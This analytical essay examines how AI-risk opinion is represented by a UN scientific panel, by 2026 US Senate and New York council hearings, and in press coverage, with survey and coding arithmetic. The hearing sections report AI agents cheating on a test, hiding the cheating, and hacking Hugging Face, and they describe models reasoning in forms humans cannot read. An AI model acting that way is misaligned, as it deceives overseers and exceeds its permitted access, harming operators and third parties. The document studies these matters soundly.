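Including both interpretations was fair, although the adjectives favour the second. The press release doesn't indicate how many members prefer each one, and the brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. Two days after the brief's publication, Bengio spoke to the Security Council in much stronger terms. The difference suggests that working with 39 colleagues moderates what a concerned co-chair can publish in the panel's name.

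The brief also defines loss of control more broadly than the Safety Report did in 2025. The UN panel requires only that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, whereas the 2025 definition required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". An incident that people managed to stop could therefore meet the UN definition but not the 2025 one. Readers who compare the "broad consensus" of 2025 with the UN's warning of 2026 may overestimate how much experts have changed their minds.

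The two bodies are also not independent of each other. Besides Bengio, they share Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, UN panel members who were senior advisers to the Safety Report. The UN panel also cites that report repeatedly, including on the risk that AI's goals diverge from people's. If both bodies reach the same conclusion about control, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be.

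### Agreed text or recorded dissent

A statement that a whole panel accepts has to be consistent with every member's view. A panel drawn only from the middle half of the AI Impacts distribution could agree that the risk lies between 0.1% and 20%, or that a catastrophe "may" happen. Nate Soares would find both statements much too weak, and LeCun, who called the risk "negligible", would find them too strong. Xinhua quotes Bengio as saying that science "cannot guarantee" that AI won't cause catastrophic harm. That statement, like Max Tegmark's claim in Toronto that the risk was "not zero percent", would be true at almost any level of risk.

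Agreed wording softens the views at both extremes, but readers don't necessarily take the result as a middle position. Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) put the danger in its headline. The Fudan University commentary on the same UN panel report praised it for not simplistically describing AI as a threat. The report can support either emphasis because it doesn't state how likely a catastrophe is.

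Consensus can also remove points that have little to do with extinction. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) criticises the definition of AI that the panel's 40 members agreed on, which describes machines that perceive, learn and act but doesn't mention the people who develop and train them. Salvaggio fears that governments will copy this omission into policy, but acknowledges that the panel elsewhere blames harm mainly on "design and deployment decisions". If the panel published dissents, a member who shared this objection could have explained it in a paragraph.

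A paragraph recording dissent doesn't show how many panel members agree with it. If one member of 40 rejects a finding for which the evidence is strong, giving that member as much space as the other 39 creates false balance. Publishing the number on each side would fix this, but it would also give governments a reason to nominate people for their opinions. A government that wanted faster AI development could nominate skeptics, and one that wanted a treaty could nominate people who expect catastrophe.

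The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for the world's governments, instead rates its confidence in its findings from very low to very high, based on how strong and consistent the evidence is. Where the evidence allows, it adds a likelihood with a fixed meaning, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The finding that AI agents sometimes violate instructions would probably receive a high confidence rating, because there are documented cases. An estimate of the chance of permanently losing control would receive a low one, because evidence is limited and experts disagree. Policymakers could use such ratings to see which of the UN panel's statements are well established, though not how many experts hold each view.

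To show how widely each view is held, the AI panels could cite surveys of outside experts, as the UN panel already did for economics. A paragraph on loss of control could give the spread of researchers' estimates, the survey's date, response rate and exact question, and the best arguments for a high and a low figure. Panel members wouldn't have to vote, and the report would include a small minority's reasons without making it look like half the field. The main obstacle is the quality of the surveys. A panel that used the AI Impacts figures would need to be as open about their age and low response rate as the UN panel is about gaps in the economic evidence.

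## Legislative hearings and briefings on AI risk in autumn 2026

One politician usually decides who speaks at a legislative hearing or briefing, whereas dozens of governments were involved in the international scientific panels on AI. US legislators held three such hearings or briefings on the danger of losing control of AI within three weeks in September and October 2026. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face that summer, and a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned from Anthropic in alarm.

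| | Briefing for senators, 16 September (as announced) | Senate hearing, 30 September | New York City Council hearing, 5 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | Senator Bernie Sanders | Senator Josh Hawley, subcommittee chair | Julie Menin, council speaker |
| Outside experts | Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark, Ajeya Cotra | Chris Painter, Marius Hobbhahn, Paul Ohm, Kurt Gaudette, Daniel Kokotajlo | Jacob Coxon, Daniel Kokotajlo, Alex Turner |
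| AI companies | None | None | Policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta |
| Reported refusals | None | Sam Altman of OpenAI | SpaceXAI |
| Open to the public | No | Yes | Yes |

None of these experts is known for arguing that the risk of catastrophe is negligible.

### How legislators choose witnesses

The chair of a US Senate committee or subcommittee draws up the witness list, usually after talking to the ranking member, the senior member from the other party. Senate rules also let the minority party call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing if most of its members on the committee ask. These arrangements balance the parties, but they balance opinion about AI only if the parties disagree with each other about it, and in September 2026 both parties were divided. Hawley, a Republican, wanted regulation that much of his party opposed, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal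 had co-sponsored one of his bills, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

Committee rules don't cover a private briefing, so Sanders could invite anyone he liked. The New York council can order people to attend, and it did so for its October hearing.

All three conveners were also promoting legislation. Sanders had endorsed a ban on superintelligent AI in early September, and a week after his briefing he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the bill, as PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports. The day before his hearing, Hawley announced a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design. Menin's council was considering ten AI bills. A politician promoting a bill has an obvious motive to pick witnesses who make it look necessary. But a politician whom those experts had already convinced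 would also sponsor the bill and invite them, so doing both doesn't show bad faith.

### Sanders's private briefing

Sanders invited his fellow senators to the briefing in a letter quoted by Curi (2026) in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*. He promised an hour with "some of the leading experts in the world" on the "extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity" and on "this recent incident". The incident could have been Coxon's resignation post, which the letter had just mentioned. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, took it to mean the Hugging Face hack. That reading fits the choice of Cotra, a safety researcher who had helped investigate the hack.

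Hinton has put the risk at 10% within 20 years, and at above 50% without giving a timeframe. Tegmark, who argued the concerned side at the Munk Debate, co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Curi gives no probability for Cotra.

Stan called the guest list notable because nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. Neither report makes clear whether Sanders had asked the companies. In August, Sanders (2026) had already written to Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg that new stories appeared almost every day about how they were "losing control" of their technology.

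Sanders had convened a similar line-up in April for a public discussion that he livestreamed from the Capitol. Tegmark, the Montreal researcher David Krueger and two Chinese scholars warned that unchecked AI development poses an existential risk, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen objected that some of the speakers came from China. Sanders answered that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi, scientists from the two countries could too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

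The September briefing almost certainly took place. Three days after the announced date, Cirrone's *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (2026) reported Tegmark's view that concern was finally breaking through in Washington "after a bipartisan Senate briefing". That doesn't establish how many senators came, or whether Hinton and Cotra both spoke.

### Three speakers drawn at random

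In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extreme outcome, depending on the question. If Sanders had drawn three speakers at random from those researchers, the chance that all three would belong to this group is between

0.38³ ≈ 0.055 and 0.51³ ≈ 0.133,

or about 5% to 13%. At least 87% of random line-ups would include someone who put the risk below 10%.

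This is decent evidence that Sanders didn't choose the speakers at random, but much weaker evidence of bias, because he may have had other reasons for his choice. One purpose of the briefing was apparently to examine an incident, and Cotra may have been invited for having investigated it. If so, Sanders chose only two speakers for their wider views, and two randomly chosen researchers would both put the risk at 10% or more between 14% and 26% of the time.

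The line-up also depends on the pool it is drawn from. At the February 2026 summit on existential security, at least three-quarters of the attendees who published their answers put the risk at 14% or more. Three people drawn at random from that group would all give estimates above 10% at least 42% of the time. A convener who asks for people who work on the problem will therefore often get a concerned line-up without screening anyone's opinions, although inviting them rather than machine-learning researchers in general already makes that outcome more likely.

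The survey may also be out of date, because researchers answered it nearly three years before the Hugging Face hack. The share of researchers answering 10% or more could equally have risen or fallen since then. If it had risen to 70%, three researchers picked at random would all be in that group 34% of the time.

The calculation would count heavily against Sanders if he had presented his guests as a cross-section of the field. He wrote in his letter that the subject was danger, so senators knew they would hear a warning, and legislators have good reason to hear warnings from the people who take the danger most seriously. But he also called the guests leading experts, and a senator who heard all three agree could easily conclude that experts in general agree. Sanders could have reduced that risk in under a minute by reading out the spread of answers from a survey of experts.

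### The Senate hearing on "rogue AI"

Hawley's witnesses came from a wider range of professions. Painter is president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and investigated the Hugging Face hack. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. Ohm teaches law at Georgetown University, and Gaudette is a senior vice president at the industrial security firm Dragos. Kokotajlo used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project.

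Much of the testimony was about past incidents. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that, by Painter's figures, OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test, some 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it. Hobbhahn called the recent incidents "our warning shots". When asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form people couldn't clearly interpret, he answered, "Minus 12 months", because researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English.

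In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gives a 50% chance that companies will automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. He fears that if far more capable agents then behave as the Hugging Face agents did, "we may not notice until it is too late".

Ohm and Gaudette spoke about narrower problems. Ohm recommended strict liability, under which a developer pays for certain kinds of harm even if nobody can prove carelessness. Gaudette said that AI wasn't necessarily inventing new ways to attack industrial equipment but was making attacks faster and easier. He described an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, that tried thousands of passwords and failed because the utility had changed the default passwords. His account was the closest reported testimony to Yann LeCun's view that ordinary engineering can manage the danger.

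It would have been worth hearing from a witness who believed LeCun's explanation of the hack, that people had built bad sandboxes. That explanation might even have suited Hawley, because his liability bill would punish carelessness. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that he had already called OpenAI's conduct "reckless". An organiser who sorts witnesses only into concerned and skeptical could miss that a skeptic about extinction may support a particular law.

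Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI replied that the invitation had arrived on the Friday, five days before the hearing, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks. Five days is short notice for a chief executive, but in the statement Roll Call quotes, OpenAI didn't give a reason for the refusal or offer to send someone else.

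The hearing lacked facts more than opinions. Kokotajlo testified that there had been several rogue swarms of agents. He said METR could investigate only one of the incidents and that its investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises. No witness could account for the other incidents. Senators also couldn't ask Altman how his position had changed. At an earlier Senate hearing, described in the blog post *A live look at the Senate AI hearing*, he had said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous". Kokotajlo told the subcommittee that by September 2026 Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier".

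Senators also hear from many people who never appear on a witness list, as OpenAI's mention of its dozens of meetings shows. Two days before the hearing, Senate Majority Leader John Thune met Amodei in his office, according to Nichols (2026), in *GOP's lost week*. The next day, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson met AI executives behind closed doors. In June, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had declined to testify at a public hearing on AI. He later had a private dinner with Republican senators, which Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO’s Private Dinner with Republican Senators*. Companies had no seat at either Senate event but clearly had a good deal of senators' time, so any assessment of whether senators hear a fair range of views should count those conversations too.

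### The New York City Council hearing

The October hearing was the only one of the three at which AI companies answered questions. It was also the first hearing since 2022 in which all 51 council members could take part. Menin and Carmen De La Rosa chaired it. Coxon testified voluntarily. Kokotajlo and Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified remotely under subpoena, which Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, calls rare for the council.

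Coxon told the council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path, and Turner puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only about one researcher in ten gave an extremely bad outcome a 25% chance or more, so two researchers picked at random would both have done so about 1% of the time. The comparison is rough because losing control might not lead to extinction, but Coxon and Turner were clearly much more worried than most of the field.

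That is unsurprising for people who had left AI companies over their principles, and councils rarely invite employees who are content. But former employees can describe what happens inside a company, which most outside skeptics cannot. Coxon said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and "people do not check it that carefully anymore". Turner described sending 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures to Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, to try to stop a deal with the Pentagon. Google signed the deal while two senior policy executives were still supposed to be evaluating what he had sent. A council member could reasonably trust these accounts without accepting either man's forecast.

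Stan (2026) reports in *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* that policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not put a number on the worst-case risk when the council questioned them. They may not have had an estimate, and they may also have known that any figure would become a headline. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who is not on its policy staff, had publicly given a figure of more than 10% the month before. SpaceXAI ignored its subpoena, and Menin planned to go to court.

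Company staff don't necessarily represent the skeptical view of AI risk, so a hearing that pairs them with critics may look more balanced than it is. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Someone like Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI's effects to arrive slowly, would have disagreed with people on both sides of the New York hearing.

The three events also drew on a small group of experts. Ten people filled the eleven places, because Kokotajlo testified twice within a week. He told the council much the same as he had told the Senate, including a warning that safety fixes might prove to be "duct tape". Cotra and Painter both relied on the METR investigation for what they knew about the Hugging Face hack, so a legislator who followed all three events should count their accounts of it as one source of evidence.

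### The Insight Forums of 2023

In 2023, critics complained that the Senate gave AI companies too large a role. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, ran nine closed meetings that he called AI Insight Forums. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, which organised them, wrote that it wanted them to complement the usual committee process, since AI didn't fall neatly under any single committee.

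Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates attended the first forum on 13 September 2023 (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*). Leaders of labour and civil-rights groups came too, but the executives attracted most of the attention and criticism. The day before, Lazzaro (2023), in *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I*, had objected that the government was limiting who took part. Warren said she didn't understand why Schumer had barred the press, and complained that senators sat there without asking questions, according to Fortune (2023). Hawley, who would run a hearing without any AI company in 2026, objected to inviting monopolists to advise Congress. Schumer replied that senators needed to hear from experts on such a technical subject, and compared the process to the one that had produced the previous year's law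 on semiconductor manufacturing.

Schumer's forums did include experts concerned about AI risk. The Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough* reports that Tegmark was one of 23 experts Schumer invited to the second forum, on innovation. His *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* makes five policy recommendations. By comparison, he was one of three speakers at Sanders's briefing.

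The eighth forum, on 6 December 2023, dealt with catastrophic risk, and its title included "guarding against doomsday scenarios". The guests included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Malo Bourgon, who runs the institute where Nate Soares is president. Andrew Ng and Martin Casado, who both think fears of extinction are badly overblown, also attended. So did Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Aleksander Madry of OpenAI, and Janet Haven of Data & Society, a research group better known for studying the harm technology does now. None of the 2026 events had as wide a range of opinion.

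A line-up like that needs more seats and more time than Sanders had in his hour, and leaves each guest only a few minutes. It also doesn't remove the problem of motives. Ng and Casado both invest in AI companies, so anyone inclined to dismiss Kaplan because of his employer had an equally good reason to dismiss them.

Warren's complaint about closed doors applies to Sanders's briefing as well as to Schumer's forums. Privacy may let senators ask basic questions without embarrassment, but it also prevents experts who weren't there from correcting what a speaker said. This matters most when all the speakers have similar views.

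### Lawmakers who doubted the warnings or the companies

The ranking Democrat on one committee, speaking anonymously, expressed the bluntest doubt about Coxon. "I think he's wrong", the lawmaker told Solender (2026) in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, adding that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Coxon's view is extreme compared with the survey results, so the lawmaker had good reason to want strong evidence. But the case for a policy on AI risk doesn't depend on Coxon being right. Many researchers who find extinction unlikely still put it at 5% or 10%, and a government would act on a far smaller chance of a reactor meltdown. The same lawmaker thought Congress needed to understand AI better and supported a select committee to study it.

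A second doubt is about sincerity. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that some people argue that talk of doom is another way to advertise how powerful the product is, and that society should concentrate on effects at a human scale. The advertising explanation fits a chief executive better than it fits Coxon, who gave up his equity in Anthropic when he quit. It also doesn't fit Kokotajlo well, since he left OpenAI partly to criticise the industry.

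Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, questioned the companies' motives. "I'll give you three letters: I-P-O," he told Axios, referring to an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public. He added that he trusted the companies "like a rest-stop bathroom". Kennedy's point is fair, but it doesn't show whether the companies' warnings overstate or understate the danger. A company that wants investors might exaggerate how powerful its AI is, and might also play down how dangerous it is.

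Kokotajlo offered senators a way to test whether AI companies sincerely support slowing down. He cited recent estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and proposed cutting that share to, for example, 10%. If the companies' support were genuine, progress towards automated AI research would visibly slow. If it were a cover for regulatory capture, meaning rules that the industry shapes for its own benefit, progress would continue as before. This is a good test of sincerity, but it wouldn't show whether the companies' fears are justified, because a company can be sincere and mistaken.

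Concern about capture had already arisen in the Senate. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself. These groups wanted rules because they took the danger seriously, which also made them distrust the rules under discussion.

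Other lawmakers accepted that there was a danger but doubted that Congress could help. Senator Ron Johnson had little confidence that Congress would find the right solution and preferred to preserve competition. Senator Rick Scott said the companies had to do the right thing themselves. Their fellow Republican John Hoeven answered that AI needed the force of law "like for any other industry", and Thune said the threats were real and required at least some guardrails.

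The main objection to regulation at Hawley's hearing was competition with China. Senator Joni Ernst said that China wouldn't pause if the United States did, and the Democrat Gary Peters also feared that slowing down would put the country at a disadvantage. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China, which restricts the internet so severely, would let rogue agents run loose in its own economy. In the reports by Roll Call and Liu, none of the senators on the subcommittee dismissed the warnings as false. They argued about what other countries would do, which AI researchers are no better placed to answer than anyone else. None of the five witnesses specialized in China, whereas Sanders had included two Chinese scholars on his panel in April.

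## Which experts the press quotes on AI risk

Reporters covering the warnings that prompted the legislative hearings of autumn 2026 often had only hours to decide whom to quote, while the legislators had days or weeks to choose their witnesses. The reporters also reached far more people.

The warnings began on Tuesday 8 September, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Evan Hubinger, still at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That Saturday, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry should slow down and warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote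 the same weekend that AI development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

Researchers had issued similar warnings for years without attracting this much attention. Fortune (2026) offers several explanations, including the Hugging Face hack, which gave people a concrete example of AI going rogue, and public anxiety about jobs and data centres. Coxon also went on a media tour the day the post appeared, so he was easy to quote.

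### Five stories, source by source

Five explanatory stories from that month show how one might measure the balance of sources. Axios published two on 9 September, the story on the extinction debate and a question-and-answer explainer, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The same evening, PBS News Hour broadcast a seven-minute interview, *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). The Associated Press (AP), which supplies stories to thousands of outlets, published the other two. Veiga's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) explained the dispute on 14 September. Barbara Ortutay and Kelvin Chan followed on 23 September with a guide to doomsday scenarios, which Claims Journal, an insurance trade site, reprinted as *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026).

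The table lists the main living people, other than elected politicians, whose views on the danger each story reports.

| Story | Concerned | Skeptical | Where the skeptic appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, explainer | Coxon (formerly Anthropic), Altman (OpenAI), Roman Yampolskiy (University of Louisville), Elon Musk (SpaceX), Amodei (Anthropic), Geoffrey Hinton (formerly Google) | Yann LeCun (AMI Labs) | Just past halfway |
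| Axios, extinction debate | Coxon, Hubinger (Anthropic), Hinton, Musk, Amodei, Paul Christiano (OpenAI's board) | None | – |
| PBS News Hour | Coxon, Hubinger (not by name) | David Sacks (investor and presidential adviser), paraphrased | Second half |
| Veiga, AP | Amodei, Coxon, Altman | None | – |
| Ortutay and Chan, AP | Coxon, Amodei, the philosopher Nick Bostrom | Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade (SentinelOne, a security firm) | Fourth paragraph, before anyone else speaks |

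These five American stories were hand-picked to illustrate a method, so they prove nothing about the press as a whole. A sixth story, CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?*, broadcast on 27 September, has a similar line-up. David Pogue talked to Hinton, Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, all of whom are concerned about AI risk.

The shortage of skeptics has an innocent explanation, since the news was a warning from insiders and the stories had to quote the people who gave it. It is more surprising that seven of the eight concerned people in the two Axios stories have worked for a leading AI company, with Yampolskiy the only exception. The skeptics also have ties to the industry. LeCun runs an AI company, Sacks invests in technology, and Guerrero-Saade sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. Nobody in the first four stories argued that AI will change society slowly, as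 Arvind Narayanan does, or that its present harms deserve attention first.

The three skeptics also objected to different things. LeCun disputed the probability, telling Axios' readers that catastrophe was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Sacks, as the PBS guest paraphrased him, questioned motives, saying that companies make gloomy claims to promote their models, raise money and shape regulation. Guerrero-Saade did both, calling the arguments "sci-fi" and adding that they help AI companies recruit. Companies could have all the motives Sacks described and the danger could still be real, so anyone counting skeptics should record the two objections separately.

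PBS's only guest was Amrith Ramkumar, the Wall Street Journal reporter who had interviewed Coxon the day before. Ramkumar relayed Sacks's objection and replied by pointing out that Coxon had quit and had nothing obvious to gain. That is a reasonable reply, but Sacks wasn't there to respond. He might have said that Coxon's former employer could still gain from the publicity.

### What a count of sources misses

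A reader would probably get a better idea of how far experts disagree from Veiga's story than from the Axios explainer, although the explainer is more balanced by the table's count, with one skeptic to Veiga's none. Veiga writes that there is "no consensus" on how likely the scenarios are, and answers the question of how reasonable the fears are with "No one knows." The Axios explainer ends with scientists sounding the alarm "that the chances are real".

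The explainer gives a range of estimates. Yampolskiy's is 99.99%, Musk's about 20%, Amodei's 10–25% and Hinton's 10–20%, while LeCun gives no number but clearly means a small one. If we use the midpoint of each range, the median of the five is Amodei's 17.5%, three and a half times the median of 5% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey of researchers. Some of the gap may come from different definitions of doom, and researchers may have become more worried since 2023. But famous people with memorable numbers are also a poor sample of the field. Neither Axios story mentioned any survey of researchers, and nor did Veiga's story or the PBS interview.

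Hinton's statements are hard to classify. Axios also quotes him as saying that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess", which is nearly what LeCun said. A coder who labelled quotations would count that remark as skeptical, while one who labelled people would count Hinton as concerned and miss his doubts about the number. Coders would also need a rule for experts who are long dead, since Veiga's story cites warnings from the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener.

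Headlines can give a different impression from the text. The radio station WGAU ran the AP guide under a headline that suggested a warning, about scenarios "that researchers say could put humanity at risk". The title on the browser tab for the same story suggested a dispute: "A look at AI doomsday scenarios and their skeptics" (WGAU's *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026)).

### How to measure balance properly

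Content analysis is the standard method for quantifying a large body of news. Researchers first define a set of articles, such as every article mentioning both AI and extinction that fifty named outlets published in September 2026. They then code all of the articles or a random sample, so that their expectations can't influence which ones they read.

Wire stories complicate the count because several outlets can run the same story, sometimes with changes. Claims Journal reprinted Ortutay and Chan's piece eight days after ABC News carried it as *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). ABC11's version of Veiga's story has a paragraph about Altman that another version lacks. Each AP story should count once if the aim is to measure what journalists chose to write, but every reprint should count, ideally in proportion to its audience, if the aim is to measure what readers saw. Counting reprints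 could make a single reporter's choice of sources look like the habit of an entire industry.

The next step is to write a codebook, a set of rules for deciding who counts as a source, who counts as skeptical, and how to classify someone like Hinton. It should also cover prominence. A skeptic who appears in the fourth paragraph reaches more readers than one near the end, because many people stop partway through, and a direct quotation usually carries more weight than a paraphrase.

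At least two people should then code some of the same articles without consulting each other. The raw share of cases on which they agree can be misleading when most sources fall into one category. Suppose two coders label 100 sources and agree on 90 of them, and each labels 85% of the sources "concerned". If they had assigned their labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on

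0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745,

or about 75% of the sources. A common measure called Cohen's kappa gives the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible. Here it is

(0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61.

Many researchers want a figure of about 0.8 before they rely on such codes, so 90% agreement would not be enough here. The two coders would agree on only ten of the 20 sources that at least one of them called skeptical.

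### The ten scholars with 70% of the mentions

The best-known finding about AI experts in the news is that a few academics receive most of the mentions. It comes from *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a 2019 Reuters Institute factsheet by J. Scott Brennen and colleagues. They used Google Scholar to find the 150 most-cited AI academics in the UK and the same number in the US, then searched 34 British and 80 American news outlets for their names, going back to 1980. The ten most mentioned academics received 76.9% of the mentions in the UK and 70% in the US, and more than half of the 150 in each country had never been mentioned.

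*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) misreports this finding by attributing 70% of the media space to the ten most cited scholars. In the factsheet, the ten scholars most cited by other researchers received only 7.5% of the media mentions in the UK and 3.6% in the US, and there was no detectable link between citations and mentions.

"Media space" is also too broad, because the percentages are shares of the mentions of these 300 academics, not of everyone reporters quote about AI. The Reuters Institute's earlier *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* found that academics made up about 17% of the sources in British coverage and industry 33%. If ten academics took 76.9% of the academics' share, they would account for about 13% of all sources, and probably less, since academics outside the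 top 150 are quoted too. Musk, who is not an academic, appeared in 12% of the articles in that earlier study.

Ties to industry predicted who appeared in the news far better than citations did. The 16% of the academics who had an industry affiliation received 64.8% of the mentions. Companies have large press offices, but they also hire academics who are already famous, so it isn't clear whether the affiliation or the attention came first. Journalists told Brennen's team that they return to people who speak well and answer quickly, and some admitted to reusing quotations from other outlets, so a scholar who has appeared in one article is likely to appear in more.

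Something similar may have happened in September 2026. Both Axios stories of 9 September repeated earlier estimates by Hinton, Musk and Amodei. The factsheet's figures show that a few people dominated, but they are from before ChatGPT, and Brennen's team did not record what any of the academics thought about catastrophic risk.

### Which risks make the news

Ryazanov and colleagues studied 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Coverage rose tenfold after the launch. Experts and political leaders became more central to it, and reporters linked AI with danger more often. Together, these changes suggest that concerned experts became more prominent, but the team did not classify the experts' opinions. It also left out sites that require a subscription, including the *New York Times*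 and the *Washington Post*.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) measured which AI risks the news covers, using articles published in the US, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa between January 2022 and October 2024. Social, economic and environmental risks received the most coverage overall, though noticeably less in Israel and India than in the other four countries. In the US, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use of AI, while left-leaning outlets wrote most about social, economic and environmental risks. A reader's choice of news outlet can therefore affect which risk seems most pressing.

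The second study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covered 27 countries and sorted the risks into six categories. Existential risks ranked fifth, behind societal, legal, content-safety and cognitive risks and ahead of environmental risks. Environmental risks belonged to the most common category in the first study, but that study used a published scheme that groups them with social and economic risks. As with the University College London survey of researchers' worries, the ranking depends heavily on which categories the analyst merges.

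The six-country study began with 921,057 links. Removing press-release sites, aggregators and other unlisted sources left 178,172, and paywalls and dead pages reduced the set to 31,252. If outlets with paywalls cover AI differently, the results miss that difference. GPT-4o, a language model, did much of the coding. The team had checked 300 articles by hand and found that 77% described some effect of AI, but the model found an effect in only 67% of the full set. Chance is unlikely to produce a gap that large in a random sample of 300, so the model probably missed some effects.

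By December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a study that counts concerned and skeptical voices in news about AI risk. The closest may be a conference paper, *AI Experts as sources in Dutch Daily newspapers 1950-2024*, which examines how five newspapers used and presented AI experts. Claims that the press favours "doomers" or gives skeptics too much room are therefore based on impressions.

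### How quotations affect perceived consensus

In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff measured balance in climate coverage by coding 636 articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural variation alone explained it. Another 35% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution, 6% presented the human contribution alone, and the remaining 6% emphasised doubts about it. The main international assessments had by then concluded that humans were contributing, so the Boykoffs argued that reporters' effort to be balanced had produced a bias.

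Their study measured articles, not what readers believed after reading them. Derek Koehler tested readers in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). One experiment used the real votes of a panel of economists. The economists nearly all agreed on some questions, such as whether a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy standards for cars (93% agreed and 2% disagreed). They were split on others, such as whether a $9 minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs (38% agreed and 36% disagreed).

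Every participant saw the full count of the economists' votes. Some also read a comment from one economist on each side. Those who read the comments perceived less agreement among the economists overall, and their ratings differed less between questions with a consensus and those without one. On the questions with near-consensus, they were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy.

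The comments had this effect even though participants could see the correct numbers. Two vivid quotations can evidently leave readers with a less clear sense of a statistic they have just seen, which is discouraging for the most obvious remedy, printing a survey result next to the quotations. The survey result may still help, since both groups Koehler compared had the count and differed in whether they saw comments, so the comparison doesn't show what the count itself contributed.

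In a related experiment, Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke (2013) had people read news articles about the supposed link between vaccines and autism. Those who read an article giving both sides were less certain that vaccines are safe, and more likely to think that experts were divided, than those whose article said only that there is no link.

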